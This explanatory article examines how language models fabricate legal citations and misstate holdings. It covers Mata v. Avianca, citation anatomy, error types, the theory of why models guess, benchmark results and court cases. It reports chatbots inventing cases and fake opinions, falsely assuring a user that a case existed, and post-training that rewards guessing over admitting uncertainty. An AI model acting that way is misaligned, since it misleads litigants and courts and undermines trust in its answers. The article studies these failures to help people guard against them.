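# Stopping fabricated legal authorities from spreading through web text and model outputs

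## What a legal citation is and how it can be false

Lawyers in common law countries argue from past court decisions, and they cite each decision so that readers can look it up. Some citations are false. A fabricated authority is a case, statute or quotation that does not exist. If the case is real but the court never made the ruling that the writer credits to it, the error is a misattributed holding. The term "false authority" covers both. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, produce both kinds. *Mata v. Avianca*, in which a federal judge in New York sanctioned two lawyers in June 2023, made the problem widely known.

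### The invented Varghese decision

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca in February 2022, saying that a metal serving cart had struck his knee on a flight from El Salvador to New York in August 2019. The Montreal Convention, a treaty on international air travel, gives passengers two years to sue, and Avianca asked the court to dismiss the claim as too late. Mata's lawyers needed a reason why the two-year period had stopped running. One possible reason was that Avianca had filed for bankruptcy in May 2020, which automatically halts most lawsuits against the debtor.

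Steven Schwartz, who did the research, had always practised in state courts, and his firm's research subscription gave him little access to federal cases. He turned to ChatGPT, which he thought was a kind of search engine. Judge Castel (2023) reconstructed the exchange from the chat log in *Opinion and Order on Sanctions*. Schwartz first told the chatbot to argue that the bankruptcy had paused the time limit for suing, and it answered in general terms without citing a case. He then asked for case law, for specific holdings and for more cases, and "the chatbot complied by making them up."

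The best known of the results is *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, supposedly a 2019 decision of the federal Eleventh Circuit appeals court that said exactly what Mata needed. His brief of March 1, 2023 quoted it at length. In *Lawyer cites fake cases invented by ChatGPT, judge is not amused*, the programmer Willison (2023) used the court filings to describe what happened next. Avianca's lawyers replied on March 15 that they could not find *Varghese* by name or citation, the quoted words in any case, or the older case cited in the quotation. The court ordered Mata's lawyers to produce copies, and they produced excerpts that ChatGPT had also written. Avianca's lawyers then searched Westlaw, a commercial legal database, and found no such case in the published volumes. They also searched PACER, the federal courts' online record system, for the docket numbers printed on the excerpts and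 found that the numbers belonged to different cases.

When Castel inquired, the clerk of the Eleventh Circuit confirmed that the decision was not authentic. Its docket number belonged to another case, and the page cited for it falls 48 pages into *J.D. v. Azar*, a decision of a different appeals court. Castel called its legal analysis "gibberish." The text begins with Susan Varghese suing over a death, switches without explanation to Anish Varghese, whom an airline had bumped from an overbooked flight, and stops without a conclusion.

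Schwartz had looked for the full decision and failed to find it. "Maybe it's unpublished," he recalled thinking. "Maybe it was appealed." Castel found that Schwartz and Peter LoDuca, the colleague who signed the filings without reading any of the cited cases, had acted in bad faith. He gave much weight to the ten weeks in which they stood by the cases after Avianca's warning. He fined them and their firm $5,000 jointly and made them write to Mata and to every judge whose name ChatGPT had put on an invented opinion. Fortune (2023) reported that he also dismissed Mata's suit, in a separate ruling, because it was filed too late. The lawyers whom Schwartz and his firm hired to defend them mistakenly listed three of the fake cases as authorities in their own brief and had to correct it.

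### Precedent, holdings and the parts of a citation

If *Varghese* had been a real case, it might have saved the suit. A precedent is a court's decision on a disputed point of law, which later courts treat as part of the law. The point the court decided is called the holding. The rest of the opinion, such as the story of the overbooked flight or a judge's passing remarks, is not binding.

How much a holding counts depends on which court made it. The American federal system has 94 district courts, where trials take place, with the courts of appeals above them and the Supreme Court at the top. Wayne (2025) explains in *Which Court Is Binding?* that a court must follow the courts above it that cover its territory, while decisions from anywhere else are persuasive, meaning they carry only the force of their reasoning. New York lies in the Second Circuit, so even if *Varghese* had been a real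 Eleventh Circuit decision, Castel could have declined to follow it. But ChatGPT had also supplied *Miller v. United Airlines* and attributed it to the Second Circuit, whose holdings he would have had to follow.

The full citation in Mata's brief began with the parties' names, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines Co., Ltd.*, and continued with 925 F.3d 1339 (11th Cir. 2019). The reporter citation is the part before the parentheses, and it refers to volume 925 of the *Federal Reporter*, third series, starting at page 1339. The parentheses contain the court and the year. To cite a particular passage, a writer adds a pincite, which is the exact page number. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) uses the example of *Aves v. Shah*, 997 F.2d 762, 767 (10th Cir. 1993), where the decision starts on page 762 and the supporting passage is on page 767. Many decisions never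 appear in a printed reporter, and lawyers cite those by a database number such as 2019 WL 1396975, where WL stands for Westlaw.

All these parts have to agree with one another. This redundancy helped Avianca's lawyers, who could check the name, page, quotation and docket number separately, and each check failed.

A correctly cited case may no longer be good law, because a higher court may have reversed it or a later one overruled it. Lawyers check this with a citator. Emory Libraries' *Case Law and Citators* describes the main ones: Shepard's on Lexis, KeyCite on Westlaw and BCite on Bloomberg Law. A citator traces a case's history through the courts, flags later decisions that overruled or limited it, and lists everything that has cited it. By June 2026, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), Shepard's listed 289 court decisions citing *Mata* and KeyCite listed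 265. Free research sites rarely include a citator, and even the best citator records only what later courts did with a case, so it doesn't show whether a brief describes that case correctly.

### Five kinds of error

Liu and her co-authors, working at Princeton, sorted the errors that courts had found in actual filings into five types.

A non-existent citation refers to a case that does not exist. For example, a plaintiff in Nevada who had no lawyer cited "Graham v. Nyquist (1974)", but there is no such decision. *AI Hallucination Cases*, a running database by the scholar Damien Charlotin, lists another example, *Southern Specialties, Inc. v. Pulido Produce, Inc.*, which did not appear in Westlaw, Lexis or PACER.

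In a name mismatch, the case name and the reporter citation refer to different cases. A lawyer in a suit against Colgate-Palmolive cited *Tinch v. Video Indus. Servs.*, a Pennsylvania decision supposedly dated March 27, 2019, under the Westlaw number 2019 WL 1396975. That number belongs to *Dolberry v. Jakob*, which a federal court in New York decided one day later.

A wrong pincite gives the right case but the wrong page. Liu and colleagues found a human error of this kind in a brief from *Gametek v. Zynga*, written before the chatbot era. The brief cites page 67 of the Supreme Court's *Benson* decision for something on page 68, which misled nobody about the law. A wrong pincite is not in itself a false authority, but in a long opinion it can delay the discovery that the supporting passage doesn't exist.

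A false citation can name a real opinion but quote words that are not in it. Spotlight PA (2026) reported on a hearing at which a Pennsylvania judge interrupted a lawyer to go through the errors in his brief. The brief quoted *Bayada Nurses*, a 2010 ruling of the state's Supreme Court, as saying that agencies may not enlarge a statute "under the guise of interpretation." The quoted sentence is not in the opinion, but it sounds like something a court would write, and a reader who knew the field might well accept it without checking.

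The remaining type is misrepresented content, where the case exists but does not support the point it is cited for. In a Pennsylvania defamation suit, a defence lawyer wrote that *Blackwell v. Eskin* required a plaintiff to show the precise content and origin of the defamatory words. Liu and colleagues found that the opinion does not address that question. Charlotin's database has a more obvious example, in which a lawyer cited a patent case as authority on breach of contract.

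Lexis uses four categories of false citation, according to UNC Law Library, and none of them covers pincites. One of the four, an invented case name attached to a real but unrelated citation, fits *Varghese* better than anything in the Princeton scheme. The errors also occur together, and the text of *Varghese* contains four of the five types. It cites a *Hyatt v. North Central Airlines* that does not exist, pairs the real case name *Zicherman v. Korean Air Lines* with a page that belongs to another case, attributes words to the Supreme Court's *El Al* decision that do not appear in it, and supports its bankruptcy point with *In re Rimstat*, which is about sanctions for lawyers' misconduct.

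An existence check is enough to catch a non-existent citation or a name mismatch. It consists of looking up the reporter citation, seeing whether a case comes up, and comparing the names. A misquotation, a misrepresented holding or a wrong pincite will pass this check because the case exists and the name is right. Catching those errors takes a support check, in which a person or program consults the opinion itself. A text search will usually settle whether a quotation is accurate. Checking a pincite requires a copy that shows the reporter's page numbers, which free collections sometimes lack. Checking a holding requires reading the opinion and occasionally debating what it means, because lawyers can disagree in good faith about how broadly a court ruled.

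An existence check can also fail on a genuine case. Roughly one in ten of the real citations that Liu and colleagues gathered from older appeal briefs used Westlaw or Lexis numbers that CourtListener, a large free database, could not match to a case. Schwartz's "maybe it's unpublished" could therefore explain some failed searches, but it was a bad explanation for *Varghese*, because a citation to the *Federal Reporter* gives the volume and page where the decision is supposed to be published.

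### Why a false authority does more harm than a wrong fact

A wrong date in a brief may lose someone the case, but the mistake usually goes no further, because most lawsuits are decided on who did what and set no precedent. Mistakes about the law can spread because courts rely on earlier decisions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning* distinguishes two kinds of authority. A decision has theoretical authority if the circumstances in which a court made it are good grounds for thinking it correct, much as one might trust a careful expert. It has practical authority if it partly makes the law what it is. Common law precedents have a strong form of practical authority. A court must follow a binding decision even if the higher court was wrong when it made it, unless the new case differs in some relevant way.

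An invented case has no such force by itself. Castel wrote that a fake opinion is not "existing law." But when a real court relies on one, it produces a genuine ruling, with a genuine citation, based on a case that doesn't exist. That ruling passes an existence check. It also passes a support check, because a later lawyer can accurately cite what the court said. Only someone who also checks the cases cited in the ruling will find that one was invented.

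This is a practical worry because courts have already come close to it. In July 2025, Julien Neals, a federal judge in New Jersey, withdrew an opinion after a lawyer pointed out its fabricated quotations and misstated holdings (Cronkite News, 2025). The legal news site Above the Law (2025) found an order in a case involving Elon Musk with a quotation that is not in the opinion it cites. The site suspected AI was involved and worried that the next court to read the order might take it as settled. Higher courts can reverse such decisions, and Wayne notes that a district court's decision never binds any other court. A published appeals court ruling with the same flaw would be much worse, because it would bind every district court in its circuit.

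Castel also listed more immediate harms. Opponents spend money exposing the fakes, judges lose time, and the client may lose the benefit of arguments from real cases. He added that a litigant who dislikes a genuine ruling might one day pretend to doubt its authenticity.

Lawyers misrepresented legal authorities before chatbots existed. Castel cites a lawyer whom a court admonished in 2013 for using ellipses to change what a holding said, and another who in 1993 relied on a decision without mentioning that a higher court had overturned it. Liu and colleagues write that outright fabrications "existed but were rare" and point to one in Puerto Rico in 2009, but they give no count, so the rarity is an informed impression. The human errors they list from briefs of 2012 to 2021 are mostly slips, such as a misspelled party, two transposed digits, or "so theoretical and broad" where the court had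 written "so abstract and sweeping." Invented cases with invented quotations are a different kind of error, but some lawyers still explain them as slips. Two who filed briefs with several non-existent cases in the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit blamed innocent typing mistakes and denied that AI could have been involved. The Ninth Circuit (2026) had by then found similar problems in other briefs of theirs, and disciplined them.

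The new kind of false authority starts as a language model's output. A lawyer or self-represented litigant copies it into a court filing, and a judge may repeat it in an order. Databases, news sites and blogs then publish the filing and the order. From there, the false authority can enter a search engine's index or the text used to train the next language model.

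## Why language models invent cases and misstate holdings

Schwartz thought ChatGPT was a kind of search engine, but a chatbot without a search tool has no case database. It writes a citation as it writes any other text, by predicting what is likely to come next. This explains most invented cases but only partly explains misstated holdings, which can occur even when the model has the whole opinion in its input.

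### How a model writes a citation

A language model produces text in tokens, each a word, part of a word or a few digits. It gives every possible next token a probability based on the text so far, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. It learned those probabilities from its training corpus, which includes a great deal of American case law.

Suppose a user asks for an Eleventh Circuit decision holding that an airline's bankruptcy pauses the time limit for suing. In legal writing a case name usually follows an argument like that, so the model produces one, probably a passenger's surname followed by "v." and the name of an airline. It then adds a volume number, likely in the 900s for a case from about 2019, because the *Federal Reporter*'s third series had reached that range by then. A page number follows, then a court that matches the request and a year that matches the volume.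 This is an illustration and not a trace of what ChatGPT computed in *Mata*, but it fits the result. The case ChatGPT cited there did not exist, although the volume it cited, 925, does contain decisions from 2019.

The model never compares the finished citation with a list of published decisions. It generates a correct citation to a famous case such as *Miranda v. Arizona* in the same way. The digits are right because the training text repeats them so often that they become by far the most likely ones.

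A setting called temperature controls how often the model picks a less likely token. At zero, the model always picks the most likely token, but the resulting text can still be false. In *Large Legal Fictions*, Dahl, Magesh and colleagues (2024) ran most of their tests of legal knowledge at zero and still got more wrong answers than right ones.

Follow-up questions tend to make fabrication worse, because the model continues from text that now includes the invented case. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad et al., 2026), which tested long conversations in law and three other fields, found that early errors led to later ones in this way. After the court in *Mata* demanded copies of the decisions, ChatGPT produced fake opinions to match the fake citations.

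### Rare cases and the minimum error rate

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) work out how often such errors should occur. Three of the four authors worked at OpenAI. Their mathematics concerns the base model, after it has learned from the corpus but before its developer trains it as an assistant.

They start from a simpler task. Mix true statements with an equal number of false ones and sort them into two piles. Any language model can do this, because it gives each statement a probability, and a threshold on that probability separates the piles. Writing a true statement is at least as hard as sorting, since the writer has to avoid every false alternative. Kalai and colleagues turn this into an inequality:

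error rate ≥ 2 × (share of statements sorted wrongly) − (number of valid answers ÷ number of possible errors) − δ

The last term, δ, measures miscalibration, roughly how far the model's probabilities depart from the frequencies in the training text. Ordinary training keeps δ small, because a model with a large δ could improve its training score just by scaling some of its probabilities up or down. If no pattern separates true statements from false ones, sorting them is guesswork. Half are then misclassified, and the error rate for generated statements approaches 100%.

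Page numbers are patternless facts of this kind. Volume numbers rise over time, so a model can learn roughly which volumes belong to 2019. But it can't predict from the serving-cart injury in *Mata* that the sanctions opinion starts on page 443 of its volume rather than page 451. A model can therefore get the predictable parts of a citation right while guessing the rest.

For arbitrary facts there is a more specific result. Let N be the number of training examples. The singleton rate, sr, is the number of facts that appear exactly once, divided by N. E is the smallest number of wrong answers available for any question. Then, with a probability of at least 99%,

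error rate ≥ sr − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

When there are many examples and many possible wrong answers, the two middle terms are close to zero, so a base model's error rate is at least roughly the share of training facts that appear only once. If 20% of the birthdays in a corpus appear only once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

The number of facts that a training corpus mentions only once can be used to estimate how many it leaves out. The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing, whose method I. J. Good published in 1953. If many items in a sample turn up only once, many others have probably not turned up at all. When a fact is missing from the corpus, the model can only guess or decline to answer.

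Suppose a corpus contains 100 million statements that pair a case with its reporter citation. Of these, 95 million concern cases that appear repeatedly, and the other five million each concern a different case that appears only once, so the singleton rate is 5%. A wrong answer could be any of perhaps a million combinations of volume and page, so 2/E is negligible. The next term is (35 + 6 × 18.4) ÷ 10,000, or about 1.5 percentage points. Subtracting this from the singleton rate implies that a well-calibrated base model would get at least 3.5% of citations wrong, if users asked about cases in the same proportions as the corpus mentions them.

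Lawyers often need a decision on an odd point from one particular court, so their questions probably lean towards obscure cases. If a fifth of the questions concerned cases that the corpus never mentions, a model that always answered would get nearly all of that fifth wrong. These figures are made up for the example, and Kalai and colleagues did not measure the singleton rate of case law.

### Why later training leaves guessing in place

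Developers turn a base model into an assistant partly by rewarding good answers in post-training, and they could reward it for saying that it knows of no such case. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests reward guessing instead. Most give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know," so guessing never scores worse than declining. A model with a 30% chance of producing the right citation earns 0.3 points on average by guessing and zero by declining. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks the researchers examined gave no credit for admitting uncertainty, and the tenth gave some.

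Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold, t, in the question and deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. With t at 0.9, the deduction is nine points. The 30% guess now scores 0.3 − (0.7 × 9), or −6 points on average, and answering has a positive average score only if the model is more than 90% sure. The *Nature* version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), calls tests with stated penalties "open rubric" evaluations and proposes rewriting existing benchmarks this way, because few leaderboards include the specialised tests for hallucination.

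The evidence for this part of the account is thinner than the mathematics. The 2025 paper offers an argument and a survey of benchmarks, but no experiment showing that a model invents less when its developer changes the scoring. There is some indirect support. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (Lou and Shin, 2026) cites a finding by Kirichenko and colleagues that training models to reason, which raises test scores, made them on average 24% worse at declining to answer. Models of similar ability also differ widely in how readily they decline, which suggests that developers can change how much their models guess. Zieminski's *Is GPT-5.5 Reliable For Citations?* reports general-knowledge results from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. When GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, failed to give a correct answer, it gave a wrong one instead of declining 86% of the time, compared with 36% for Claude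 Opus 4.7.

This is relevant to a dispute about whether hallucination is inevitable. Dahl and colleagues thought some hallucination was, based on an early version of the same mathematics and a separate proof by Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli. Kalai and colleagues disagree where finished products are concerned. They argue that a program makes no errors if it answers a fixed list of questions from a database and otherwise replies "I don't know", although it is a badly calibrated model of language. Their argument seems right, and it suits legal research because "I know of no such case" is often the correct answer there.

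Two other objections concern how well the theory fits the law. *Innovation* (2026), a theoretical paper, points out that the earlier framework has no notion of truth beyond the source of the training documents. It would therefore class a real decision as a hallucination if that source could never produce it, and a fake decision as a fact if the source did produce it. The 2025 version separates valid statements from errors, but it derives its inequalities by assuming an error-free corpus. Kalai and colleagues expect errors to be worse with real corpora but give no formula for how much worse. The singleton theorem also assumes that each question has a single right answer besides "I don't know". A request for supporting authority may have many good answers or none, so the theorem explains wrong page numbers better than it explains why a model invents a case on request.

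### What the models of 2023 knew about real cases

Dahl and colleagues, working mainly at Stanford and Yale, were the first to systematically measure this problem in law. They sampled 5,000 cases from each level of the federal courts and put more than 800,000 queries to GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 and Meta's Llama 2. All four models are now obsolete, so the results are historical, but they show where models' memory of case law fails.

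The easiest of the 14 tasks were to determine whether a case existed and to identify its court, opinion author and citation. Harder tasks were to determine whether the court had affirmed the decision below, or to provide a quotation, a case that the opinion cites, or the year a later court overruled the case. The hardest were to determine whether two cases agreed, or to state a case's facts, history, legal question or central holding. For nine tasks, the researchers had the answers in databases. For the other five, they asked the same question twice and counted an error only if the two answers contradicted each other, so those error rates are minimums.

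Across the nine tasks with known answers, GPT-4 was wrong 58% of the time and Llama 2 88%. GPT-4's errors on some of the tasks show how much depended on the court:

| What GPT-4 had to supply | Supreme Court | Appeals courts | District courts |
|---|---|---|---|
| The court that decided the case | 0% | 49% | 83% |
| The author of the opinion | 80% | 96% | 92% |
| A case that the opinion cites | 83% | 96% | 93% |
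| The citation, given the name | 69% | 47% | 27% |
| The central holding (minimum) | 60% | 83% | 77% |

The zero in the first row was easy to achieve because the prompt included the citation, and the *U.S. Reports* contain only Supreme Court decisions. The fourth row is an exception to the general trend. Dahl and colleagues did not count refusals as errors, which may partly explain the low figure for district courts.

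Obscurity also mattered among Supreme Court cases. The researchers ranked the cases by how central they are in the citation network, and for three of the four models, errors fell sharply above the 90th percentile. The models did best on cases from the 1950s and 1960s and worst on the oldest and newest. These results roughly fit the singleton argument. The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., is an exception. Lawyers regard it as highly influential, but the models did worse on it than on any other circuit.

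The 58% figure is not an estimate of how many citations in a chatbot's brief would be false, because the sample gave old and forgotten cases as much weight as recent ones. The test also included questions that lawyers rarely ask a chatbot, such as who wrote an opinion.

Asking a model to check itself helped little. Most of the models tended to answer "yes" when the researchers asked whether a case existed, even if it was fake. Schwartz had also asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was a real case, and it replied that it was. All four models were also overconfident. GPT-4 was the most accurate, but its confidence matched its accuracy less closely than GPT-3.5's or PaLM 2's did.

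The researchers then asked about Supreme Court dissents by judges who had not dissented, and asked when Supreme Court cases that were never overruled had been overruled. GPT-4 accepted the false premise in 69% of the questions about dissents and 53% of those about overrulings. PaLM 2 accepted it in nearly all of both. Llama 2 accepted it in almost none, but often because it denied that the case or the judge existed.

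This weakness is worst for people who cannot tell that their premise is false. Lou and Shin argue that self-represented litigants bring popular misconceptions about the law to a chatbot and are poorly placed to notice when it builds on them. Lawyers can also start from a false premise, as Schwartz did when he asked for cases and took for granted that they existed.

### Eight free versions of ChatGPT

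The best series of measurements of citations in drafted documents comes from Princeton. Liu and colleagues tested eight models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1, each of which had been the default in the free version of ChatGPT. They took filings that courts or researchers had flagged for false citations, wrote prompts that might have produced them, and gave the same 92 prompts to every model. One prompt detailed a woman's finances and asked for an objection, citing relevant cases, to a magistrate judge's recommendation that she be required to pay court fees. They do not mention a search tool in their account of the experiment.

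The researchers checked more than 8,000 model-generated citations in CourtListener and Westlaw. They counted a citation as false if the case did not exist or its name did not match the reporter citation. The early GPT-3.5 models got about 25% wrong. The best GPT-4o release, from mid-2024, got 1.23% wrong. GPT-5.1 got 6.57% wrong, a statistically significant increase over that GPT-4o release (p = 0.001).

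Newer models also cited more cases per document, and less familiar ones. Later courts had cited the median case from GPT-3.5 more than 500 times, compared with 105 times for the GPT-4o model with the lowest median. Less familiar cases may fit a legal argument more closely, but they are harder to check, and by the singleton argument a model is also more likely to get them wrong. That might explain some of the rise after GPT-4o, although the experiment was not designed to find the cause.

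The 736 documents contain more than 8,000 citations, or about 11 each. If errors were independent, a document with 11 citations would have a 13% chance of containing at least one false citation at GPT-4o's best rate and a 53% chance at GPT-5.1's. Errors probably cluster, so the true shares would be lower, but a rate that sounds tolerable for one citation is much less tolerable for a whole brief. The prompts may also be harder than average because they came from filings that already contained errors. However, the count excludes real cases cited for propositions they do not support.

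*LegalCiteBench* (Chen, Yin and Zhou, May 2026) tested how well language models supply legal authorities without outside sources. Phala's summary page, *LegalCiteBench* (2026), gives results for 20 models on about 24,000 questions drawn from 1,000 American opinions. Even the strongest model scored below 7 out of 100 at retrieving the right citation, and nearly all had high rates of misleading answers. According to Phala Network's *Legal Citation Benchmark*, the answer key consists of the citations that the judges themselves used. A model could name a different case that is real and just as apt, so a score of 7 does not mean that 93% of the answers were inventions.

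Fan and colleagues found errors in about 30% of cases for their best set-up, Claude Opus 4.5 with web search, but that figure combines law with medicine, research questions and coding. None of these tests repeats the Princeton drafting exercise on models released in 2026, so they cannot show whether the rise from GPT-4o to GPT-5.1 continued.

### Misreading a real case

A model that invents a case is missing a fact, but a model can have the right case, the right citation and even the full opinion and still misstate what the court decided.

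Sometimes a model has learned a case's name and citation but little of its content, so it fills in a holding that sounds right. Liu and colleagues took 300 holdings that models had stated for real cases in the study by Dahl and colleagues and checked them against Westlaw. Only 42 were correct. The original study had found no contradiction in 115 of the 300, so in at least 73 the model was wrong without contradicting itself.

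Models still make errors when they are given the opinion and don't have to rely on memory. Demir and Canbaz (2026), in *When Citations Mislead?*, tested seven models on 3,396 short claims about 85 recent decisions of New York's highest court. Lawyers often put such a claim in parentheses after a citation, beginning with a word like "holding" or "reasoning." Each model received the full decision and had to say whether it supported the claim, contradicted it, or did not address it. They used a language model to write the claims, including subtly false ones that, for example, changed "admissible if" to "admissible regardless of" or added a plausible detail that the court never mentioned.

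The best models were right up to 97% of the time, but their mistakes included marking unsupported claims as supported. All the models were worse at spotting missing support than contradictions, and they did worst when a claim said that the court had relied on a precedent the opinion never mentions. Missing support is harder to detect because the model has to check the whole opinion, whereas one conflicting sentence is enough to reveal a contradiction.

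Legal writing may add to the problem. Demir and Canbaz note that lawyers overwhelmingly cite cases to support their claims. The millions of briefs a model is trained on therefore contain many claims followed by a supporting citation, and relatively few followed by an admission that the case does not address the point. This is a conjecture that their experiment does not test.

A model can also correctly quote a real, well-known rule that doesn't apply. Taranukhin and Shwartz (2026), in *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant*, give the example of someone who has lost a federal civil case against the Department of Veterans Affairs and asks whether there are 30 days to appeal. A chatbot might say yes and cite Rule 4(a)(1)(A) of the appeals courts' rules, which does set a 30-day limit. But the next paragraph of the rule allows 60 days when a federal agency is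 a party. Someone who trusted the answer might give up on day 40 with 20 days left. The singleton argument doesn't explain this error, since the 30-day rule is common. Its familiarity may even make a model more likely to give it as the answer.

Taranukhin and Shwartz list other ways a real source can fail to support a claim. The writer may present a dissent as the court's ruling, apply another state's law, or rely on a rule that has since changed. They do not count openly arguing to extend a precedent as an error, provided the writer states the current law accurately and discloses opposing authority. Their trial used 18 answers they wrote themselves, so it shows how one might label these failures but not how often models make them.

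Reviewers can usually tell a bold reading from a false one. A second expert on the Princeton team reviewed 40 of the dataset's labels for misrepresented content and agreed with the first reviewer on 95% of them, and the rest were borderline.

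## How false authorities get from drafts into briefs and court orders

Several people have a chance to stop an invented case that has been put in a court document: the drafter, any supervising lawyer, the opposing lawyer, the judge's law clerk and the judge. Courts have recorded instances in which all of them failed to stop it, and others in which the judge's own staff introduced the error.

### Who files them

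Most people whom American courts have caught filing false authorities had no lawyer. Pfefferkorn (2025), in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, analysed the American entries in Charlotin's database as of October 9, 2025. Self-represented litigants had made the filings in 160 cases, and lawyers or paralegals in 114. A person without a lawyer has no supervisor and often no access to a legal database, so the only person checking the filing on that side of the case is an untrained reader.

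Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford, looked more closely at the 114 cases. The court orders ran from June 2023, when Castel sanctioned Mata's lawyers, to October 7, 2025. She read the orders to find out which side had filed the false authorities and who its lawyers were, and checked the dockets when an order lacked those details. She took each firm's size from its website or another published source, and sometimes guessed that a lawyer practised alone. Some cases involved two firms, as when a local firm filed a brief that another firm had drafted, so she counted 129 firms and government offices.

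Solo practitioners made up 65 of the 129 and firms of two to 25 lawyers another 51, together 90%. Only two firms, K&L Gates and Morgan & Morgan, had more than 1,000 lawyers. The false authorities came from the plaintiff's side in 64 cases and the defendant's in 35. The other 15 cases were matters such as bankruptcies and tax disputes. Only 34 of the cases identified an AI tool. ChatGPT was involved in 18 of them, Westlaw's AI products in six and Lexis's in three.

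These figures describe who gets caught, and they don't show that small firms are more careless. Pfefferkorn notes that small and solo practices dominate the American legal profession, but she has no figure for their share of all filings. ChatGPT may top the list simply because more lawyers use it. Her sample also mixes proven AI errors with suspected ones, and it was soon out of date. Charlotin had 712 decisions from around the world by the end of December, about 90% of them from 2025, and was adding five or six a day, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). The database had contained no American prosecutors in October, but a murder appeal in Georgia provided an example the following spring.

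### The checks before a ruling

The drafter has the clearest duty to check citations. In *Noland v. Land of the Free* (2025, reprinted in the State Bar of California's *Is the Use of AI a Choice?*), a California appeals court wrote that no filing should contain a citation that the responsible lawyer "has not personally read and verified." The lawyer had not read the cases his AI tools cited, and 21 of the 23 case quotations in his opening brief were fabricated. Most of the cases were real, so checking only whether they existed would not have exposed the false quotations attributed to them.

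Lawyers' explanations for skipping this step tend to be ordinary. Roxanne Bonar, who defended a woman in a dispute over a dog, had no paid subscription to a research service, and Schwartz had only a limited one. Court TV's *Prosecutor apologizes for fictitious cases cited by AI in Supreme Court brief* quotes Deborah Leslie, the Georgia prosecutor, as writing that she had wanted to "provide a more detailed explanation of the relevant legal principles." She conceded that nobody had independently verified the AI's case references. Pfefferkorn also points to heavy caseloads and a lack of support staff, which were problems long before chatbots.

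A second lawyer often shares responsibility for a filing but may trust the drafter's research without checking it, as LoDuca trusted Schwartz's in *Mata*. Large firms with several layers of review have the same weakness. A footnote in the Supreme Court of India's *Pooja Ramesh Singh v. Jammu and Kashmir Bank Ltd* (2026) recounts an English case, *Cork v. Smith*, in which a junior associate at Pinsent Masons accepted a statutory quotation that the firm's internal AI program had invented, and the supervising partners did not notice. When the High Court asked about the text, the firm sent a letter with a misleading explanation that the program had also helped to produce.

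Judges disagree about how much a supervisor should have to check. When Georgia's highest court admonished Leslie's office along with Leslie, two justices dissented from that part, reasoning that an elected district attorney must be able to rely on her staff, each of whom takes an oath. The majority replied that Leslie had filed the papers on the office's behalf. Supervisors in busy offices do rely on their staff, as the dissent said, so a supervisor's name on a brief is weak evidence that anyone has looked up the cases.

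Opposing counsel seem to have the strongest motive to check a brief for false authorities. UIC Law Library's *Hallucinated Law vs. the Duty to Verify* explains that American lawyers have no general duty to police the other side's filings, but courts increasingly expect them to notice false authorities. In *Elizondo v. City of Laredo* (2025), a federal court in Texas asked all parties to flag citation errors because undetected ones could lead to "an outcome unsupported by law." In June 2026, a federal appeals court found that roughly half the cases in a petitioner's brief in *Perez-Castillo v. Blanche* either did not exist or were wrongly attributed to the Seventh Circuit. At oral argument, the judges had asked the government's lawyer whether the government should have noticed, and indicated it could have been more diligent.

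In *Landberg v. City of New York*, a suit over a fall on a loose brick, judges preparing for the 2026 argument found at least three apparently fictitious cases in the plaintiff's brief and ten more that it misrepresented. Neither defendant had mentioned them. When the court questioned the landowner's lawyer about this, Judge Valerie Brathwaite Nelson said that a lawyer who did the work of reading and responding to the brief "would have to notice." The City's lawyer, questioned next, said she had read the brief but concentrated on the part that concerned the City.

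The defendants in *Landberg* won anyway, and so did those in *Noland*, who answered the plaintiff's arguments on their merits and learned of the fabrications only after the court demanded an explanation. These wins suggest that opposing lawyers miss fabrications because they can often defeat a weak argument with the facts or better cases, without reading the cases the other side cites. A client also may not want to pay for the extra reading. Some lawyers do check the other side's citations. In *H. C. v. Contreras*, a California Court of Appeal case about a protective order for a child, the father's closing brief contained fictitious case law, and the mother's lawyers promptly told the trial court.

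If opposing counsel miss a false authority, only the judge and the judge's law clerks are left to catch it. Clerks are usually young lawyers who research and draft for a judge, and in some chambers they run every draft opinion through citation-checking software. Checking the parties' citations as well takes time that many courts lack. Bloomberg Government quotes Marina Garcia Marmolejo, a federal judge in Laredo, who wrote that her court had "scant resources to spare" for finding AI errors. A New York magistrate judge who found five non-existent cases in one motion complained that he had to study the law on lawyers' misuse of AI instead of resolving a routine procedural question. The Supreme Court of India wrote that courts "implicitly trust lawyers" who refer to precedents, and that verifying every one would be a hardship.

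### Orders that a party's lawyer writes

That trust matters most when a lawyer writes the court's order. After a hearing, a judge may announce a result and ask one side's lawyer to draft a proposed order. Once the judge signs it, the lawyer's words become the court's. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Georgia Trial Court Cites Likely AI-Hallucinated Cases (Possibly Borrowed from Party's Filing)* notes that this is common in many state courts. The post discusses a Georgia appeals ruling of June 30, 2025, the first in which the blogger had seen a court note that a judge had included an AI-hallucinated citation.

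*Shahid v. Esaam* (2025), a case in the Court of Appeals of Georgia, arose from a 2022 divorce. Sufyan Esaam had obtained the divorce after notifying his wife, Nimat Shahid, by publication, a method for people whom the other side cannot find. She had moved to Texas, and she asked the trial court to reopen the case, arguing that he had not tried hard enough to locate her. His lawyer, Diana Lynch, opposed the request with seven citations, none of which appeared to exist. The trial court denied the request in an order that relied on two of them and named Lynch as the person who had prepared it.

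On appeal, Shahid pointed out the two fictitious cases. In her brief in response, Lynch ignored the point and cited 15 cases. Seven were fictitious, and four were real but irrelevant to her arguments.

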